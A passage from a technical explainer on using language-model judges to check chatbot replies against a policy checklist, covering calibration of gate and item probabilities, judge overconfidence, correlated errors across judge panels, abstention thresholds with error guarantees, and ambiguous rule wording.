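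With a soft gate, the judge has to answer more questions. *Probabilistic Cascading for Large Scale Hierarchical Classification* (2015) describes the same extra work for document categories, where the software has to calculate a probability for every category instead of following one branch. A checklist can avoid much of this work, because the chance of a violation is never higher than the chance that the gate is open. If G has less than a 0.05 chance of being open and no other rule is in doubt, the judge can skip A and B, because their answers cannot change the decision to pass.

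### Calibrating the gate and the items

The thresholds only make sense if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 80% of the cases given a 0.8 chance of a violation should turn out to be violations. The gate's probability has to be calibrated across all conversations, and an item's probability across those where the gate is truly open.

Checking only the product can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the judge gives G a chance of 0.3 instead of 0.6, and gives A and B each a chance of 1 instead of 0.5. A and B each still have a 0.30 chance of being violated, so checking either item alone reveals no error. But the chance of at least one violation is now 0.30 instead of 0.45.

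Calibrating the items on all conversations causes a different error. If the developer labels item A "not violated" wherever the gate is closed, the calibrated number already includes the chance that the rule does not apply. In the example it would be 0.30, and multiplying by 0.6 again would give 0.18. If the developer instead labels those conversations "violated", because a reply about pasta does not ask about safety, the number would be far too high.

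Chen and colleagues avoid both errors in the first stage of training by using only X-rays labeled with the broader finding to train the part of the model that recognizes a narrower one. In a checklist, too, people should decide which gates are open for this purpose, because the judge misses some gates and falsely opens others.

The developer should then check the product as well. Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks*, used a tree of two-way decisions to sort images of 1,000 kinds of objects. The individual decisions were well calibrated, but their product became too low as the tree got deeper, and the calibration error grew roughly in proportion to the depth. Correcting the final probabilities as well improved them on all nine datasets tested. The error from multiplying probabilities should be much smaller in a checklist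 with only one or two gates.

The labels used for calibration should come from the same kind of case as the ones to be judged. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), thirteen judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarization. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another. With eight small judges, a standard correction called Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of these transfers, compared with 12% when it was fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new task. With temperature scaling, a simpler method, the figures were 13% and 9%, so the choice of method also mattered. The results suggest that a few labeled self-harm conversations may be more useful for calibrating A and B than many ordinary ones.

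Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions in that study. The judges accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, for a penalty of 0.5. A correction fitted on several other tasks raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728 because it pushed many scores below the threshold. A developer should therefore also measure the average penalty of the final decisions on labeled cases.

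### How well language-model judges estimate their own errors

Many LLM judges are overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly gave confidences between 90% and 100% but were right much less often. GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 to 47 percentage points, depending on the source of the confidence score. Choosing a more accurate model may not help, since the most accurate of the 15 models tested on 200 questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

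The probabilities a model assigns to its answer words can be even less informative, as with the value above 0.9999 that Xu found. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that these probabilities exceed 0.999 when the judge answers in a structured format. For three Qwen models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. Qi and colleagues instead derive confidence from the smaller checks the judge writes out before its verdict. With this method, a right verdict from GPT-4.1-mini had a 72% to 91% chance of receiving higher confidence than a wrong one, depending on the benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. For the Qwen models, the range was 56% to 70%.

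Another approach estimates uncertainty from the judge's sensitivity to wording. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the judge each criterion in six prompts with the same meaning. Uncertainty is highest when three prompts lead to "satisfied" and three to "violated". The researchers compare the measured uncertainty with about 2,000 labeled judgments and give uncertain criteria less weight in the score. This weight cannot be used in the soft-gate formula because it is not the probability of a violation. The share of prompts that lead to "violated" could be used instead, after calibration.

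*Decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, may be easier to use. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice. Jev's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points. The Decider's differed by an average of 8 points on chemistry and 15 on health advice, where it was overconfident in both "yes" and "no" answers.

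### Judges that make the same mistakes

Counting the votes of several judges helps less with calibration when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Nine agreeing judges should hardly ever be wrong if their mistakes are independent. But if *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions, each with 100 human answers, about whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked several groups of judges which of two responses was better.

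| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. The nine votes were equivalent to about two independent votes. The questions were difficult and people often disagreed on them, but the figure was also about two on a separate test of preferences between responses.

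The three frontier models in the last row were each right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Better models and different vendors therefore don't guarantee independence. Adding open models to a panel of frontier models increased the number of equivalent votes, but the three frontier models alone had the most accurate majority vote on that test.

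Decision models work differently from other judges but share many of their mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors Jev was most confident about, on criteria with several rating levels. Three other language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to another model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

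Asking a second judge to confirm each gate opening also helps less when the two judges share errors. In the earlier example, the second judge cut the 49 wrong openings to 2 or 3 if their mistakes were independent, but about 29 would remain with an error correlation of 0.56. The correlation for a self-harm gate may differ, and a developer can measure it on labeled conversations.

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the chatbot it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family.

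### Letting the judge abstain

In *selective prediction*, the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The developer chooses a target error rate and uses labeled cases to find a threshold that meets it. The confidence scores only have to be higher, on the whole, for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones, so they don't have to be calibrated.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this to judges that choose the better of two responses. They show the model a few examples of choices by human annotators, repeat this with different examples, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. The threshold comes from this procedure:

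1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count the labeled cases above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible given this count, for example at 90% confidence.
4. If this rate is within the target, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

For a target error rate of 10%, a threshold passes with 22 accepted cases and no errors, or with 38 cases and one error. The observed error rate must be well below the target, and this margin matters. Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, repeating it 1,000 times with different labeled cases. It met the target in 91% of runs and gave a verdict on 63% of the cases. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its stated confidence reached 0.85 gave a verdict on 95% of the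 cases but met the target in only 0.1% of runs.

When a judge abstains, a stronger one can take over. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, then tried GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4, which decided only 17.5% of the judged cases. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have the judge assess a factual answer from memory, search the web only if it is unsure, and abstain if it is still unsure after reading the results. With one model and a target error rate of 20%, about 45% of cases needed no search. Their proof covers a fixed pair of thresholds, but the procedure tries many pairs and keeps the best, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for this. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first produces a shortlist of responses, then selects one only if it can certify the choice.

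#### What the guarantee covers

Jung and colleagues define an error as a disagreement with the majority of human annotators. If the majority misreads a veiled message, a judge that misreads it the same way is not counted as wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where the judge abstains.

The error rate is an average over all accepted cases. Suppose the judge accepts all 1,000 conversations in the earlier example and misses all 20 that concern self-harm. Its error rate at the gate is 2%, well within a 10% target. A developer who cares about these conversations needs to set a separate threshold for them, using labeled examples of self-harm conversations. The average also gives passing a violation the same weight as failing a compliant case, although the first error is ten times worse in our example.

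A guarantee for each item does not extend to the verdict. If the gate and the three items are each wrong in 10% of cases, and never in the same case, up to 40% of verdicts could be wrong. It is better to apply the procedure to the final verdict.

#### When the cases change

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labeled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change in source by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and judging responses from others. The procedure still met its target in more than 90% of runs.

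Larger changes cause more problems. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, after changing the subject matter, the frequency of the correct options or the list itself. The target error rate was 10%. The paper's best method exceeded this target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, where a valid guarantee would allow about 3. The same procedure exceeded it in 5 to 15 tests when it used the model's highest answer probability as the confidence score. The paper states that no guarantee is possible for changes that nobody has seen before.

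Changing the judge's prompt can have the same effect, even if the conversations don't change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a related guarantee fails when a model is calibrated alone and then is given other models' answers before producing its own. If a second judge will receive the first judge's answer in use, it should also receive that answer during calibration.

A judge's confidence may not reveal that something has changed. On prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge tested in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) performed close to random guessing but was still confident. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends monitoring the thresholds over time and recalculating them when they drift. This requires a steady supply of newly labeled cases.

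### Choosing which item to resolve first

A full review may be unnecessary if a single fact would settle the decision. The developer can compare possible questions by how much each answer would reduce the expected loss. In the example, the best decision without further information is review, with a loss of 0.50.

Suppose the developer can find out whether G is open, perhaps from the user's earlier messages. G is closed with probability 0.4, and the reply then passes with no loss. If G is open, the chance of a violation rises to 0.75, and failing the reply has a loss of 0.25. The average loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

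Finding out about A helps much less. If the question about safety was not clear, the chance of a violation rises to 0.6, and failing costs 0.40. If it was clear, the chance falls to 0.3 and review is still best, at 0.50. With both answers equally likely, the average cost is 0.45. The same method gives the other values:

| Facts established | Average cost of the best decision | Saving |
|---|---|---|
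| none | 0.50 | – |
| A only, or B only | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| G only | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| G, A and B | 0 | 0.50 |

The developer should therefore look into G first, provided this costs less than 0.35. Item D is already settled, so asking about it again would save nothing.

If G turns out to be open, learning about A alone has no value, because failing the reply is at least as good as any other decision whatever the answer. Learning about both A and B saves 0.25, since the reply may meet both requirements. Code that considers one question at a time would stop too early here, so it should also try pairs.

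The same reasoning helps decide which cases to review when there are more doubtful ones than reviewers can read. Without a review, the better choice between passing and failing has its highest expected loss when the chance of a violation is 1/11, or about 0.09. A review reduces the expected loss by about 0.41 at that point, compared with only 0.05 when the chance is 0.45. With these losses, reviewers should start with cases that are probably compliant but risky to pass, even though the judge is far less certain about cases near 0.5.

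### When the doubt is about what the rule means

Some doubts don't seem to be matters of probability. The user is either at risk or not, even if nobody knows which. But whether "Are you okay?" is a "clear question about safety" depends on what the policy means by "clear", and the policy may not settle this. If it doesn't, there seems to be no fact for a 0.5 probability of a violation to measure.

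*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how model judges handle terms that are open to interpretation. OpenAI has proposed a rubric for political bias that uses terms like "legitimate viewpoints", which people understand differently depending on their political tradition. To apply the rubric, the judge has to pick one interpretation. Even a clearly worded policy leaves borderline cases. The number a model judge gives may measure only how consistently it picks the same interpretation.

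One option is to treat the probability as a prediction of what people would decide. The developer can test a claim such as "There is a 50% chance that a majority of our reviewers would call this reply a violation." The guarantee from Jung and colleagues has this form. Their judge also tended to abstain where people disagreed more. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer in the cases it left undecided, compared with 90% in the cases it judged.

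This makes the probability meaningful, but it then measures what a particular group of reviewers would say rather than what the rule requires. A different group could give a different number, and the company would still have to define "clear".

Rewriting the item can reduce the problem. In *PReMISE*, a language model revises criteria by adding applicability gates or by replacing abstract terms with descriptions of observable behavior. These and similar edits reduced the share of responses that scored well while violating a criterion's intent from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges stayed about the same, so the edits did not make the judges interpret the criteria more alike.

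Until the company defines "clear", the code can calculate the result for each reasonable interpretation. If a clear question must mention suicide or self-harm, "Are you okay?" violates item A, the chance of any violation is 0.6, and the reply should fail. If any question about the user's well-being is enough, the reply satisfies A, the chance of any violation is 0.3, and the reply should go to review. Averaging the two chances gives 0.45, the same number as before, which would send the reply to a reviewer without showing that it should fail under the stricter interpretation.
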